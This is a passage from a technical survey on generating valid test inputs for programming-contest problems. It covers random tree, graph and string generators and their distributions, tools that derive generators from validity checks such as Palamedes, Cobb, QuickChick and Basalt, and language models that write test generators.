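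Tests can cover every possible small input. There are 1,442 different trees on one to six numbered vertices, with 8,477 vertices in total. If the tree problem allowed many cases per file, one file could contain them all.

### Strings

To build a palindrome, a generator draws the first half, including the middle letter if the length is odd, and mirrors it. For a string with period p, it draws p letters and repeats them until the string is long enough. Both methods group the positions that must carry the same letter and draw one letter for each group. This makes all strings that meet the conditions equally likely, and it also works for strings that must be both periodic and palindromic. To build a string without equal neighbours, the generator draws each letter from those that differ from the one before it.

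Repeating a block of length p can produce a string whose smallest period is less than p. For example, repeating `abab` gives a string with period 2. When the specification asks for the smallest period, the generator has to check whether the block is itself a repetition and redraw it in the rare cases where it is.

Periodic strings are worth building even when the specification doesn't ask for them. Suppose a program searches for a pattern of 50,000 letters in a text of 100,000 by comparing the pattern at every position until a letter differs. On random letters, it rejects most positions after one comparison. If the text is all `a` and the pattern is all `a` except for a final `b`, every position takes 50,000 comparisons, or about 2.5 billion in total.

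A random order of m opening and m closing brackets is balanced with probability only 1/(m + 1), so the generator instead shuffles m + 1 opening and m closing brackets and treats them as a ring. Starting from zero, it adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one, then finds the last point where the count is lowest. If the count restarts from zero at that point, it stays above zero after every bracket around the ring, so removing the first opening bracket leaves a balanced string.

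For m = 3, the shuffle might give `)(()(()`. The counts are −1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, so the lowest point comes after the first bracket. Reading round the ring from there gives `(()(())`, and removing the first bracket leaves `()(())`. Each balanced string comes from exactly 2m + 1 shuffled orders, the rotations of one ring, so all balanced strings are equally likely. The procedure takes time proportional to m.

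Balanced bracket strings chosen uniformly at random are rarely deeply nested. With 100,000 brackets, the nesting reaches only a few hundred levels, compared with 50,000 when all the opening brackets come first. A parser that overflows its stack at 10,000 levels would pass any realistic number of such tests.

### Trees from Prüfer sequences

A Prüfer sequence encodes a tree on n numbered vertices as a list of n − 2 vertex numbers. The encoding algorithm repeatedly removes the leaf (a vertex with one edge) that has the smallest number and writes down the number of its neighbour, stopping when two vertices remain. cp-algorithms' *Prüfer code* explains that each vertex appears in the sequence one time fewer than it has edges, because the algorithm writes down the vertex's number each time it removes a neighbouring leaf, until the vertex becomes a leaf itself.

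Decoding uses this fact. In the sequence 1, 3, 3 for n = 5, vertex 3 appears twice, so it needs three edges. Vertex 1 needs two, and vertices 2, 4 and 5 need one each. At every step, the smallest vertex that needs exactly one more edge connects to the next number in the sequence.

| Rest of the sequence | Edges still needed by 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | New edge |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 3 | 2, 1, 3, 1, 1 | 2–1 |
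| 3, 3 | 1, 0, 3, 1, 1 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 2, 1, 1 | 4–3 |
| empty | 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3–5 |

The last step connects the two vertices that still need an edge, which produces the tree from the small input in the first section. *An algorithm for uniform generation of unlabeled trees* (Bartholdi and Diaconis, 2024) uses the same sequence as its example, except that vertex 1 never counts as a leaf.

Every sequence of n − 2 numbers from 1 to n decodes to a tree, and different sequences give different trees. A generator can therefore make all n^(n−2) trees equally likely by drawing n − 2 independent random numbers and decoding them. This gives the same distribution as the filtered strategy in the previous section but doesn't need a filter.

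Searching for the smallest available vertex from the beginning each time would take up to n² steps. Paulden and Smith (2007), in *Developing new locality results for the Prüfer Code*, describe linear-time decoding as well known, and one version is short enough to give here, for n ≥ 2:

```
def tree_from_code(n, code):
    need = [1] * (n + 1)
    for v in code: need[v] += 1
    p = 1
    while need[p] != 1: p += 1
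    leaf, edges = p, []
    for v in code:
        edges.append((leaf, v))
        need[v] -= 1
        if need[v] == 1 and v < p:
            leaf = v
        else:
            p += 1
            while need[p] != 1: p += 1
            leaf = p
    edges.append((leaf, n))
    return edges
```

The pointer p only moves upwards. If connecting a leaf to v makes v a leaf with a number below p, then v is the smallest available leaf and comes next. Otherwise, the search for the next leaf continues from p.

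A "uniform" random tree can be chosen uniformly from numbered trees or from shapes. The documentation of the Python graph library NetworkX illustrates the difference with four vertices, where the only shapes are the path and the star. A uniform choice among the 16 numbered trees gives a star one time in four, while a uniform choice among shapes gives a star half the time. Random attachment, which is uniform in neither sense, gives a star one time in three.

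The difference also affects larger trees. In a uniform numbered tree, Bartholdi and Diaconis put the expected number of leaves at about n/e, or 36,800 for n = 100,000. Random attachment gives about 50,000. Neither method produces a tree close to a star. In a uniform tree, the number of edges at each vertex is distributed like the counts from dropping n − 2 balls at random into n boxes, with one added to each count, so the vertex with the most edges usually has only eight to ten at this size. A program that scans all neighbours of a vertex for every query would be fast on these trees but far too slow on a star.

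### Valid trees can still be shallow

The height of a tree is the number of edges between vertex 1 and the vertex farthest from it. Under random attachment, vertex numbers increase along every path away from vertex 1. A particular path 1, v₁, …, v_k exists with probability 1/((v₁ − 1) ⋯ (v_k − 1)). The expected number of vertices at depth k is the sum of these probabilities over all paths with k edges. This sum is at most h^k/k!, where h = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1) is close to ln n. Since k! is at least (k/e)^k, the sum is also at most (e · h/k)^k. This bound drops below 1 once k exceeds e · h, so the height is unlikely to be much more than e · ln n.

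Devroye proved that the height divided by ln n converges to e, and Pittel found another proof. *Poisson-Dirichlet branching random walks* (Addario-Berry and Ford, 2010) sharpens this to an average height of e · ln n − 1.5 · ln ln n, up to a bounded error. For n = 100,000, the first term is 31.3 and the second subtracts 3.7, so trees tend to be a few levels shallower than 31. The probability that a tree's height differs from the average by k levels falls exponentially with k. Most vertices are much closer to the root. According to a theorem in *A random walk among random graphs* (2024), the depth of the last vertex is approximately normal with mean and variance ln n, so here it is usually between 8 and 15.

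Uniformly random numbered trees are much deeper. *Random trees have height O(√n)* (Addario-Berry and Donderwinkel, 2022) cites Rényi and Szekeres's result that the average height is near √(2πn), which is about 790 for n = 100,000.

They also use an encoding that makes the square root plausible. It reads a random sequence of vertex numbers as a route away from the root until a number repeats, then ends that route in a leaf and starts a new branch at the repeated vertex. Finding the length of the first route is therefore a birthday problem. The first repeat comes after about 25 people on average with 365 possible birthdays, and after about 400 vertex numbers with 100,000 vertices.

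For the tree problem, these differences determine whether the slow solution fails, because its running time on random queries depends on the average distance between two vertices.

| Tree on 100,000 vertices | Height | Average distance | Steps for 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star around vertex 1 | 1 | 2 | 200,000 |
| Random attachment | near e · ln n ≈ 31 | 20 | 2 million |
| Random Prüfer sequence | near √(2πn) ≈ 790 | 400 | 40 million |
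| Path starting at vertex 1 | 99,999 | 33,000 | 3.3 billion |

Forty million simple steps take well under a second in a fast language, so the slow solution passes on uniform trees too. Harder queries make little difference, because the longest path has at most twice as many edges as the tree's height. Even if every query used the two ends of that path, the total for a tree of average height would stay below 160 million steps.

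Running more tests from the uniform generator doesn't help either, because very tall trees are too rare. Addario-Berry and Donderwinkel quote a bound by Luczak: the probability that a uniform tree with n vertices has a given height k ≥ √n is at most a constant times e^(−k(k−1)/(2n)). For n = 100,000 and a height of 10,000, the exponential factor is about one in 10^217.

The same gap appears with recursive solutions in Python. Python allows about 1,000 nested calls by default, so a program that explores the tree recursively from vertex 1 would handle most uniform trees but crash on the path.

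### Choosing the depth

A generator builds a path by making each vertex the parent of the next. Contest setters also use constructions with a parameter to produce shapes in between.

The most common way to control the shape of a random tree comes from testlib, a C++ header for writing generators and validators. Its function `wnext(i, t)` draws t + 1 random numbers below i and returns the largest. For negative t, it returns the smallest of |t| + 1 draws. *Generators with testlib.h* (xuanquang1999, 2019) gives an example generator that uses this function to choose each vertex's parent, and calls t the tree's "elongation". With n = 10, the generator is likely to print a path when t = 1,000 and a star when t = −1,000.

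The same t has a weaker effect on larger trees. With n = 100,000 and t = 1,000, the last vertex connects to the one just before it only about 1% of the time. An earlier vertex j lies on a vertex's route to the root with probability 1 − (1 − 1/j)^(t+1), and the sum of these probabilities over all earlier vertices is the vertex's exact expected depth. For the last vertex, this is about 5,000, compared with about 100,000 in a path.

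For t = 20 the sum is only about 190. ifsmirnov, the developer of jngen, gives `Tree::random(100000, 20)` as an example of a "long" tree, and according to tgen's comparison, jngen chooses parents with the same weighted function. The slow solution would pass on such a tree. It is deeper than a tree from plain random attachment, but its vertices are on average less than half as deep as those of a uniform tree, which has no elongation parameter.

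A parameter that makes the height scale with n is easier to use. If the generator picks each vertex's parent at random from the k vertices just before it, each step towards the root lowers the vertex number by (k + 1)/2 on average, so the height is about 2n/(k + 1). With k = 19 and n = 100,000, the tree has about 10,000 levels, and the slow solution takes more than 300 million steps on random queries.

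A generator can also join shapes into one tree. ouuan's Tree Generator accepts short descriptions such as `ch9,0st10,9`, which attaches a star to the end of a chain. With 50,000 vertices in each part, the tree is very deep and has a vertex of very high degree, a combination that either random method would almost never produce.

### Graphs

For a connected graph, the generator starts with a random tree and adds random edges until there are m edges in total. It redraws any extra edge that joins a vertex to itself or already exists. Sparse graphs need few redraws, but for a nearly complete graph it is better to number all n(n − 1)/2 possible edges and choose distinct numbers, as described above.

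The method can produce every connected graph, but not with equal probability. It can reach a graph from any of its spanning trees (the trees inside it that include every vertex), so graphs with more spanning trees are more likely. With four vertices and four edges there are 15 graphs, all connected. Three are rings with four spanning trees each, and twelve are triangles with one extra vertex attached, which have three each. Starting from a uniform tree gives a ring 25% of the time, while choosing uniformly among the graphs would give one 20% of the time. tgen and jngen both use this method, and tgen's documentation says that neither is uniform over connected graphs.

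This bias is mild compared with the effect of random edges on distances. If a setter starts with a path on 100,000 vertices and adds 100,000 random edges, the shortest route between two vertices typically shrinks from tens of thousands of edges to ten or twenty. To keep distances large, the setter has to add edges only between vertices that are already close together. Both libraries have a function that does this by connecting vertices only to nearby ancestors in an elongated tree.

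Redrawing can fail when the generator has to find every allowed edge. tgen's developer tried to generate a graph with jngen and tgen that had n = 1,000,000 vertices and 2n − 3 edges, made up of a tree and extra edges spanning at most two of its levels. The tree has n − 1 edges, which leaves n − 2 extra edges to find, and only n − 2 allowed ones exist. jngen, which stops after 1,000 unsuccessful draws in a row, reported an error. tgen keeps track of the choices it has used and took half a second.

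To build a directed graph without cycles, the generator puts the vertices in random order and directs every edge from the earlier vertex to the later one, so no path can return to its start. Every acyclic graph has at least one such order, so the method can produce all of them, but it produces graphs that fit more orders more often. With three vertices and two edges, the directed path 1→2→3 fits one order and has probability 1/18, while the graph with edges 1→2 and 1→3 fits two orders and has probability 1/9.

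These graphs are also shallow. With n = 100,000 vertices and as many random edges, each pair of vertices is joined with probability about 2/n, so the expected number of directed paths with k edges is about n · 2^k/(k + 1)!. This number falls below 1 at k = 11. A setter who wants to test a program on long chains of dependencies has to build a chain first and then add random edges.

In a bipartite graph, the vertices are split into two sides and every edge connects one side to the other. The generator fixes sides of sizes a and b, numbers the a · b possible edges and chooses m distinct ones uniformly at random, so all graphs with m edges between these two sides are equally likely. It should also vary a and b. If it assigns each vertex to a side by coin flip, the sides of large graphs will be almost equal in size, and a program that wrongly allocates an array of size a where it needs size b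 may never fail.

A generator can make the graph connected as well by starting with a random tree. The vertices at even depth form one side and those at odd depth form the other, and adding edges between the two sides keeps the graph bipartite.

### Hiding the construction

All these constructions create patterns in the vertex numbers. Random attachment always gives a parent a smaller number than its child, and a path built in order joins only consecutive numbers. An incorrect program can pass the tests by relying on these patterns without its author noticing. For example, it might process the vertices from n down to 1, which handles children before their parents only if every parent has a smaller number than its children.

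The generator can fix this by drawing a random permutation, replacing every vertex number with its image, shuffling the edges and printing the ends of each edge in random order. This takes time proportional to the size of the graph. Random attachment alone can produce only (n − 1)! different trees, but with relabelling it can produce all n^(n−2), each with its edges in any order and direction, including an edge printed as `2 1`.

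Relabelling doesn't change the shape, though. The trees are still about 30 levels deep measured from the original root, so the slow solution still passes.

The example generator in xuanquang1999's tutorial relabels all vertices except the first. For a path, this keeps vertex 1 at one end, so a recursive program starting there reaches the maximum depth of 99,999. If the generator relabelled vertex 1 too, the program would usually start partway along the path and reach a depth of about 75,000 on average. But if vertex 1 is an end of the path in every test, a program that wrongly assumes it has only one neighbour will pass, so a careful set of tests contains both versions. The generator mustn't relabel vertices when the specification gives their numbering a meaning, for example when the input lists parents in order.

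### The setters' tools

With testlib, the generator and the validator are separate programs. The generator takes parameters such as n and t from the command line and prints one test. The validator reads the finished file and has no access to the generator's variables. The validator for one stock-market problem on Codeforces reads an integer from 1 to 100, exactly one space, an integer from 1 to 1,000,000 and the end of the line, then checks the rest of the file in the same way. Because the validator specifies the ranges separately, it can catch a wrong bound in the generator. The setter has to write the check that a graph is a tree.

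testlib also makes tests reproducible. It computes the starting point of its random numbers from the command line, so `g 100` always gives the same test and `g 100 0` gives another. xuanquang1999 warns against C++'s own random functions because their results can differ between compilers. Even with testlib's functions, drawing two numbers in a single output statement can cause trouble, since the language doesn't fix which draw comes first.

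tcframe's *Introduction* describes a different arrangement, in which the setter declares the input format and constraints in one part of a program and defines the test cases in another. A constraint is a C++ condition such as `1 <= A && A <= 1000`, and tcframe checks every generated case against it. The format is written once and shared, so spaces and line breaks can't differ between generator and validator. As with a grammar and its constraints, though, both parts share any mistake in the declaration.

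Problem setters using tcframe write their own code to construct trees. The manual's example builds a list of parents, which is easier to construct than an edge list, and converts it to pairs of vertices just before output. The example has to clear the list first because it may still contain the previous case's tree. A construction that is correct in theory can therefore still produce invalid files, so its output needs validating as much as any other generator's.

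jngen, tgen and CYaRon are mainly collections of ready-made constructions. jngen builds on testlib, while tgen is a separate C++ header. CYaRon is written in Python, and its description on PyPI's *CYaRon* page promises a set of random data within five minutes. It offers random graphs, lists of distinct vectors, and trees that range from chains to stars, but the feature list mentions no validator. Setters who use such a library have to write one separately, for instance with testlib.

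tgen comes closest to a declarative style. A setter describes a list, for example 20 values from 1 to 100, adds conditions such as "all different" or "positions 1 and 2 equal", and asks for a value. For conditions of this kind, tgen samples uniformly among all valid lists. For anything else it offers rejection sampling with a limit on the number of attempts. The documentation's example is a sequence of ten binary digits that starts with 1 and contains five ones. About a quarter of the candidates pass, so 100 attempts are ample, though choosing four of the other nine positions would give the same distribution without any discarding.

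The libraries also include inputs that no random generator would produce. jngen can construct two different strings with the same hash value, a short number that many programs compare instead of the strings. A program that compares only the hashes will treat the two strings as equal. tgen has a graph with about n edges on which SPFA, a shortest-path algorithm that is usually fast, takes on the order of n² steps. In both cases the format and invariants are simple, and the hard part is knowing which mistake or slow method to target.

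## Deriving a generator from a validity condition

Each construction in the previous section required someone to invent a technique, such as encoding a tree as a sequence of numbers. Problem setters already have to write a validator, which checks whether an input is valid. Several research tools therefore derive a generator from this kind of check, so that it produces exactly the inputs the check accepts.

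### Only valid inputs, and all of them

Here is a check for lists of numbers from lo to hi in non-decreasing order, followed by a generator for them:

```
def is_sorted(xs, lo, hi):
    if xs == []: return True
    return lo <= xs[0] <= hi and is_sorted(xs[1:], xs[0], hi)

def gen_sorted(lo, hi):
    if lo > hi or random() < 0.5: return []
    x = randint(lo, hi)
    return [x] + gen_sorted(x, hi)
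```

A generator is sound if every input it can produce is valid, and complete if it can produce every valid input. `gen_sorted` is both. Each number becomes the lower limit for the next, so the list never decreases, and the generator can produce any sorted list within the range.

If the last line calls `gen_sorted(x + 1, hi)` instead, the generator is still sound but no longer complete, because it never repeats a number. A submission that mishandles equal numbers then passes all the generated tests. Calling `gen_sorted(lo, hi)` keeps the generator complete but makes it unsound, because it produces every list of numbers in the range. Filtering the output with `is_sorted` would restore soundness but discard almost all long lists.

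Incompleteness is harder to notice. *We've Got You Covered* (LaFontaine, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) points out that a testing library can report how many inputs it discarded, but gives no such feedback about inputs the generator can't produce. The simple tree generator from the first section is sound but incomplete, and its output doesn't show that the edge `2 1` is missing.

### Running the check backwards

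*The Search for Constrained Random Generators* (Goldstein, Peleg and colleagues, 2026) presents Palamedes, a library for Lean, a programming language in which people can also write proofs. A small core program in Lean checks every step of a proof. The user writes the validity condition as an ordinary Lean function and starts a search. If the search succeeds, it returns a generator and a proof that the generator is sound and complete. A bug in the search could make it miss a generator, but Lean would reject an incorrect one.

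For simple conditions, Palamedes picks a rule that matches the condition's form:

| Condition on a | Generator |
|---|---|
| a = 5 | always return 5 |
| lo ≤ a ≤ hi | draw a number from the range |
| P or Q | choose at random between a generator for P and one for Q |
| some b satisfies P, and a and b together satisfy Q | draw b from a generator for P, then use it to generate a |

Checks on lists and trees are usually recursive, and Palamedes handles them with two standard programming patterns, folds and unfolds. A fold collapses a data structure into one value. For example, a fold that computes the length of a list starts with 0 at the end and adds 1 for each element as it moves toward the front. An unfold builds a data structure from a starting value. At each step, it either stops or produces an element and a new value to continue with.

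Suppose a fold starts with the value z and uses a function f to combine each element with the result for the rest of the list. An unfold reverses this fold if, at each current value b, it can stop exactly when b = z, and can produce an element x and continue with b′ exactly when f(x, b′) = b.

For the length, z = 0 and f(x, b′) = 1 + b′. The generator must therefore stop when b = 0, and when b > 0 it must produce an arbitrary element and continue with b − 1. Starting from k, it can produce every list of length k and nothing else. The two conditions describe a single step and contain no recursion, so Palamedes can satisfy them with its simple rules.

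`is_sorted` also has to pass the lower limit from the front of the list to the back. Palamedes handles this with an extended fold that carries a state forward. With lo as the state, each step must either stop or produce an x with lo ≤ x ≤ hi and continue with x as the new lower limit. In the generator, the "or" becomes a random choice between stopping and continuing, and x is drawn at random from the range.

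The draw is impossible if lo is greater than hi. Palamedes first attaches a test that makes the generator fail and retry in this case. An optimisation step then moves the test before the random choice, so the generator stops when the range is empty. The result is `gen_sorted` in different notation.

The same method works for binary search trees. The validity check passes a range of allowed keys down the tree. The derived generator draws a key x from the range lo to hi, then generates the left subtree with keys from lo to x − 1 and the right subtree with keys from x + 1 to hi.

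When a condition has several parts, Palamedes merges their checks into a single check that goes through the data once. For example, if a list must have length k and contain only 2s, the merged generator counts down from k and produces a 2 at each step, so it doesn't have to generate lists of 2s until one has the right length.

### Thirty of 32 conditions

Goldstein and colleagues tested Palamedes on 32 conditions: nine on single numbers, eleven on lists, nine on binary trees, and three on stacks and terms of a small programming language. It derived generators for 30 of them. The search took less than three seconds for 80% of the conditions and 50 seconds for the slowest, red-black trees. It runs only once per condition, and the finished generator often takes time proportional to the size of its output. But some of the conditions are as simple as "v = 2", so the success rate is weak evidence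 of how Palamedes would do on contest problems.

The two failures were on lists without repeated values and lists with at least one repeat. According to the paper, the checks as written are too far from the form Palamedes requires. Both keep track of all earlier values. The appendix prints the first check in a form that returns false for the empty list and therefore for every list. If the benchmark used this version, no list could pass the check. Palamedes also failed on the second check, which doesn't have this flaw. Distinct values are a common requirement in contest problems, and a setter can generate them with a simple shuffle.

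According to the appendix, four of the thirty generators can still fail and retry, though the main text gives the number as three. One draws from a range and fails only if the range is empty. The other three generate AVL search trees, red-black search trees, and trees that follow only the red-black colouring rules.

Balance causes trouble because the derived AVL generator can pick a root that leaves too few keys for one side. If a search tree must fill its first two levels with the keys 1, 2 and 3, only 2 can be the root. If the generator picks 1 or 3, one side has no keys left and it has to start again. The appendix also gives a hand-written generator that always leaves enough keys for both sides, but Goldstein and colleagues say few users would go to the effort of writing one.

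### Repairing an incomplete generator

LaFontaine and colleagues take a different approach. Their tool, Cobb, extends an incomplete generator until it covers every valid input. The user specifies the target with a coverage type, which lists what a generator *must* be able to produce, whereas an ordinary type limits what it *may* produce. One of their examples asks for all non-empty lists of at most n + 1 even numbers. This generator produces only lists with exactly n + 1:

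```
def gen_evens(n):
    if n == 0: return [2 * any_int()]
    return [2 * any_int()] + gen_evens(n - 1)
```

Cobb finds that single-element lists are missing for n > 0. It then tries small expressions, determines which lists each one would add, and discards those that add nothing. Letting the generator return `[2 * any_int()]` immediately adds the single-element lists. The recursive call has the same option, so the generator can also produce the missing lists of intermediate length.

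Mixing in arbitrary lists of integers would also make the generator complete, but unsound. Filtering out the invalid values would often waste most of the generator's work. For example, when a test needs search trees with at least three elements, about 95% of the trees from a naive generator are useless. Cobb therefore looks for the smallest addition that makes the generator complete. Almost all the repaired generators in the experiments produced only valid values.

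Goldstein and colleagues also ran Cobb on their 32 conditions. Cobb needs a partly written generator, so they gave it one version with only the control flow and another with a single gap. After 20 person-hours of adaptation, it solved 16 conditions from the first version and 18 from the second. For search trees, Cobb took 12 minutes from the first version and 46 seconds from the second, while Palamedes took 1.5 seconds.

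Search trees are an extreme case, though. Both tools solved 16 conditions when Cobb had only one gap to fill, and Cobb was faster on eight of them. It also solved the two conditions on repeated values that Palamedes did not solve. Nine of its failures were on conditions about single numbers, and Goldstein and colleagues attribute these failures to a likely bug in their setup or in Cobb.

### Generators from relations

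QuickChick, Rocq's testing library, derives generators from inductive relations, which define validity by rules for building valid objects. Two rules are enough for sorted lists:

- The empty list is sorted above any lower limit.
- If lo ≤ x and the rest is sorted above x, then x followed by the rest is sorted above lo.

QuickChick turns the rules into a generator that chooses a rule at random, draws any values the rule needs, and generates the remaining parts in the same way. It can derive the generator almost instantly, in one pass over the rules. The user has to write the condition as a relation, though, and most programmers write checks as functions.

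In the comparison with Palamedes, 20 of the 32 conditions worked in QuickChick after a direct translation, including both conditions on repeated values. Ten more required the user to merge several conditions on the same value, and one depended on the order of its parts. QuickChick couldn't handle the last one because it contained "there exists". Palamedes needs less preparation, but QuickChick is faster and more predictable.

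An earlier language, Luck, also lets the user influence how often each value comes up. *Beginner's Luck* (Lampropoulos, Gallois-Wong and colleagues, 2016) describes generators written as a validity condition with short annotations that control the distribution and how much constraint solving happens before a variable gets its value. These generators found bugs about as well as hand-written ones and needed much less code. According to Goldstein and colleagues, QuickChick can now handle almost all the conditions that Luck can.

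Some inputs are sequences of operations that depend on each other. For example, a query can read a key only if an earlier query stored it. *Trace-Guided Synthesis of Effectful Test Generators* (Zhou, Desai and colleagues, 2026) extends coverage types to such sequences.

### What no tool can derive

No derivation tool can work efficiently for every condition. *Complexity Theory of Randomised Testing* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some conditions are easy to check but have no sound and complete generator that runs in polynomial time.

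Generating can also be easier than checking. The first section mentioned a contest problem that guarantees a Hamiltonian path, which is hard to validate. A generator can put the vertices in random order, connect each to the next, and add any other edges. It can produce every graph with a Hamiltonian path, and no others, without searching for a path. This technique is called witness planting, and Yu and colleagues show that every efficient generator uses some form of it.

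They also prove, again under standard assumptions, that no library can translate every condition with "and" or "not" into an efficient generator by combining generators for its parts. Palamedes is consistent with this result because it merges the checks before deriving a generator, and it may fail to find one or find one that has to retry, as with balanced trees. Part-by-part translation is possible in principle for more limited languages, such as linear Datalog, in which each rule can use at most one recursive condition.

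### Correct support, skewed output

Palamedes guarantees which values a generator can produce, but not how likely each one is. Its generator for natural numbers returns 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise generates another number in the same way and adds 1. The number n therefore has probability 1/2^(n+1). On average, a value of 10 or more comes up once in 1,024 draws, and a value of 30 or more about once in a billion.

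The order of the alternatives in a condition also affects how likely each one is to be generated. For "a = 1 or a = 2 or a = 3 or a = 4", Palamedes applies its rule for "or" three times. If each choice is a fair coin flip, 1 has probability 1/2, 2 has 1/4, and 3 and 4 have 1/8 each. Grouping the alternatives in pairs would make all four equally likely.

`gen_sorted` also stops on a coin flip, so only one list in 1,024 has ten or more elements. With a range from 1 to 1,000, a long list reaches 1,000 after eight or nine elements on average, and every later element is also 1,000. For a fixed length, drawing the numbers independently and sorting them can produce the same lists but spreads the numbers over the whole range.

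A skewed distribution could be one reason why, in Etna, the generators derived from validity conditions did worse on red-black trees than hand-written ones.

### Proofs about the distribution

*Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) introduces Basalt, a Lean library for proving statements about a generator's distribution. The same generator code runs as a program that draws random numbers during testing and stands for a function that assigns a probability to every possible output in proofs. If these probabilities add up to less than 1, the remainder is the probability that the generator never finishes.

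The number generator outputs n with probability 1/2^(n+1). These probabilities add up to 1, so the generator finishes with probability 1. Its average output E satisfies E = ½ · 0 + ½ · (1 + E), so E = 1. A user can state these facts as theorems, and Lean checks the proofs.

The paper's second example is a generator for heaps, binary trees whose values never decrease on the way down from the root. The generator returns an empty heap with probability 1/2. Otherwise, it draws a root value and generates two heaps below it. This generator is sound and complete and finishes with probability 1, but half its output is the empty heap.

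It also has an infinite average running time. The expected number of calls C would have to satisfy C = 1 + ½ · 2C, which no finite number does. Very large heaps are rare but common enough to make the average infinite. About one heap in 560 has 100,000 nodes or more. Most tests would be tiny, and an occasional one would delay the whole run.

Sampling quickly reveals that half the generated heaps are empty. But it can't show that a generator can produce every valid input, and using it to rule out a rare bad output may take longer than running the tests. Ng and colleagues therefore recommend sampling for quick feedback and proofs for stronger guarantees.

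They adapted Palamedes and Specimen, a Lean version of QuickChick's derivation tool, to produce Basalt generators. Their largest example is Cedar, a language for access rules in cloud services. Cedar's developers took about six months to write their first working generator, which was 5,400 lines long, and have changed it almost every month since. For the new version, the language model Claude Opus 5.0 translated Cedar's validity check into 159 relations. Specimen then derived the generators and their supporting code from these relations in 57 seconds.

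Specimen can prove soundness and completeness automatically for many generators, but a language model had to write the proofs about the distribution of Cedar's generated inputs. Cedar's schemas define which types of users may perform which actions on which types of resources. One of the proofs shows that at least 27% of the generated schemas allow more than one such combination, provided the generator's settings permit it.

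In another project, a team developing a generator for the verification language Strata found a design flaw while trying to bound the expected number of loops. One parameter controlled both how deeply statements could be nested and how many a block could contain, and the best bound they could prove grew factorially with this parameter. After they separated the two limits, they could prove a bound that doesn't depend on size.

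Such a proof describes the distribution but doesn't improve it, and someone has to know which property matters. For the tree problem, that property could be the expected height.

### Lists and trees, but not yet general graphs

Goldstein and colleagues say their method extends to any recursive data type in which a value takes one of several forms, each with fixed parts, such as lists and binary trees. The benchmarks include sorted lists, lists of a given length and search trees. A contest generator also needs control over size, but Palamedes has no size setting, so the user has to include the size in the condition or edit the finished generator.

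None of the 32 conditions concerns general graphs. An unfold for binary trees generates the left and right subtrees separately, and each depends only on the value passed down to it. This works for search trees because the two subtrees use separate ranges of keys. In a graph, several edges can lead to the same vertex, and whether an edge is allowed may depend on edges anywhere else in the graph.

Cedar comes closest, because its schemas contain hierarchies in which one item can belong to several groups. The derived generator has a sparse mode for these hierarchies. Ng and colleagues proved that this mode produces only forests and that the expected number of ancestors grows at most logarithmically with a size parameter. This keeps Cedar's test inputs small, but similarly shallow trees would let the slow solution to the tree problem pass.

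The validator's check for the tree problem in the first section merges groups of vertices edge by edge, so it could be written as a fold over the edge list. Reversing the fold gives a generator that joins two separate groups with an edge until only one group remains. This generator never gets stuck, and it can produce every tree with its edges in any order and direction.

Neither paper derives such a generator. Palamedes would need another building block to draw two vertices from different groups, and it would have to find the right form of the check. The generated trees also wouldn't be uniformly distributed. If all edges between different groups are equally likely at each step, a four-vertex tree is a star with probability 4/15, compared with 4/16 for a uniform choice.

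A setter could also derive a generator for only the shape of a rooted tree, then write by hand the code that assigns shuffled vertex numbers and prints the edges. The proof would then cover only the shape, so the finished file would still need a validator.

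## Language models that write generators and validators

Before using a grammar, a constraint solver or a derivation tool, someone has to write the input specification in machine-readable form. A language model can instead start from the problem statement and either print test inputs directly or write a program that generates them. Several large projects since 2025 rely mainly on generator programs written this way.

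### Printed inputs and generated inputs

A full-size input for the tree problem has 100,000 letters and 400,000 numbers, or about 2.5 million characters. A model that prints this file must track which vertices it has already connected, over hundreds of thousands of lines. Wang and colleagues point out that the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once, limits how much the model can print, and that no model can write out a graph with a million vertices. A generator for the tree problem needs only a few dozen lines of code and can produce any number of files. The same random seed always gives the same file.

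Printing even small graphs is hard for language models. In *GraphInstruct*, Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to print graphs that follow written instructions and scored the results from 0 to 1. The gap between the strongest and weakest groups of models was largest, at 0.219, when an instruction combined several structural conditions, and was at most about 0.12 at every other level of difficulty. Contest specifications combine conditions in much the same way. However, the score also rewards variety, so it isn't a validity rate, and the study left out models specialised for reasoning.

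In *HARDTESTGEN*, He, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared printed and generated inputs on contest problems. The language model GPT-4o printed ten small inputs for each problem, of at most 300 characters each. It also wrote a Python function to generate random inputs, and the system ran this function 20 times. If the answer fell into categories such as "yes" and "no", the model wrote one function per category instead, because random inputs might almost all have the answer "no". The model also described several flawed solutions and wrote functions to generate inputs on which they fail.

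The table shows how the tests performed on programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model, and on human submissions. Each cell gives the precision, which is the percentage of accepted programs that are correct, followed by the true positive rate. Both are averages over four difficulty levels.

| Tests | Programs by the small model | Human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Printed inputs only | 42.4 / 92.3 | 62.7 / 94.2 |
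| With random or per-category generators | 64.7 / 92.0 | 76.8 / 93.2 |
| With generators aimed at flawed solutions | 79.2 / 91.7 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

The generators raised the precision considerably but caused about one more correct program in a hundred to be rejected. Time limits probably explain part of the gain. Of the wrong programs that three language models wrote for this experiment, 30.0% were too slow, compared with 14.9% of the wrong human submissions. Many slow programs fail only on long lists or large trees, which don't fit into 300 characters. He and colleagues give the example of a tree that forms a long chain, which a generator has to build on purpose.

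The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of using a program, because each row of the table also adds tests. The precision of printed tests also varies between datasets. TACO, an older dataset whose inputs a language model printed directly, reached a precision of 81.5% on the same human submissions, higher than in any row of the table, but its tests accepted only 80.8% of the correct programs.

### How CodeContests+ generates its tests

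CodeContests+ replaces the mutated tests in CodeContests with tests from model-written generators. It splits the work among agents, which are language models that each have a fixed task and revise their output when they receive error messages.

The first agent reads the problem statement and lists the conditions on the input. It looks for edge cases and for mistakes that contestants are likely to make, then writes a generator with testlib. The agent also decides which parameters the generator takes, so it has to supply about 20 commands that run the generator. For the tree problem, some of them could look like this:

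```
./gen -n 1 -q 1 -shape random
./gen -n 10 -q 20 -shape random
./gen -n 100000 -q 100000 -shape random
./gen -n 100000 -q 100000 -shape path
./gen -n 100000 -q 100000 -shape star
```

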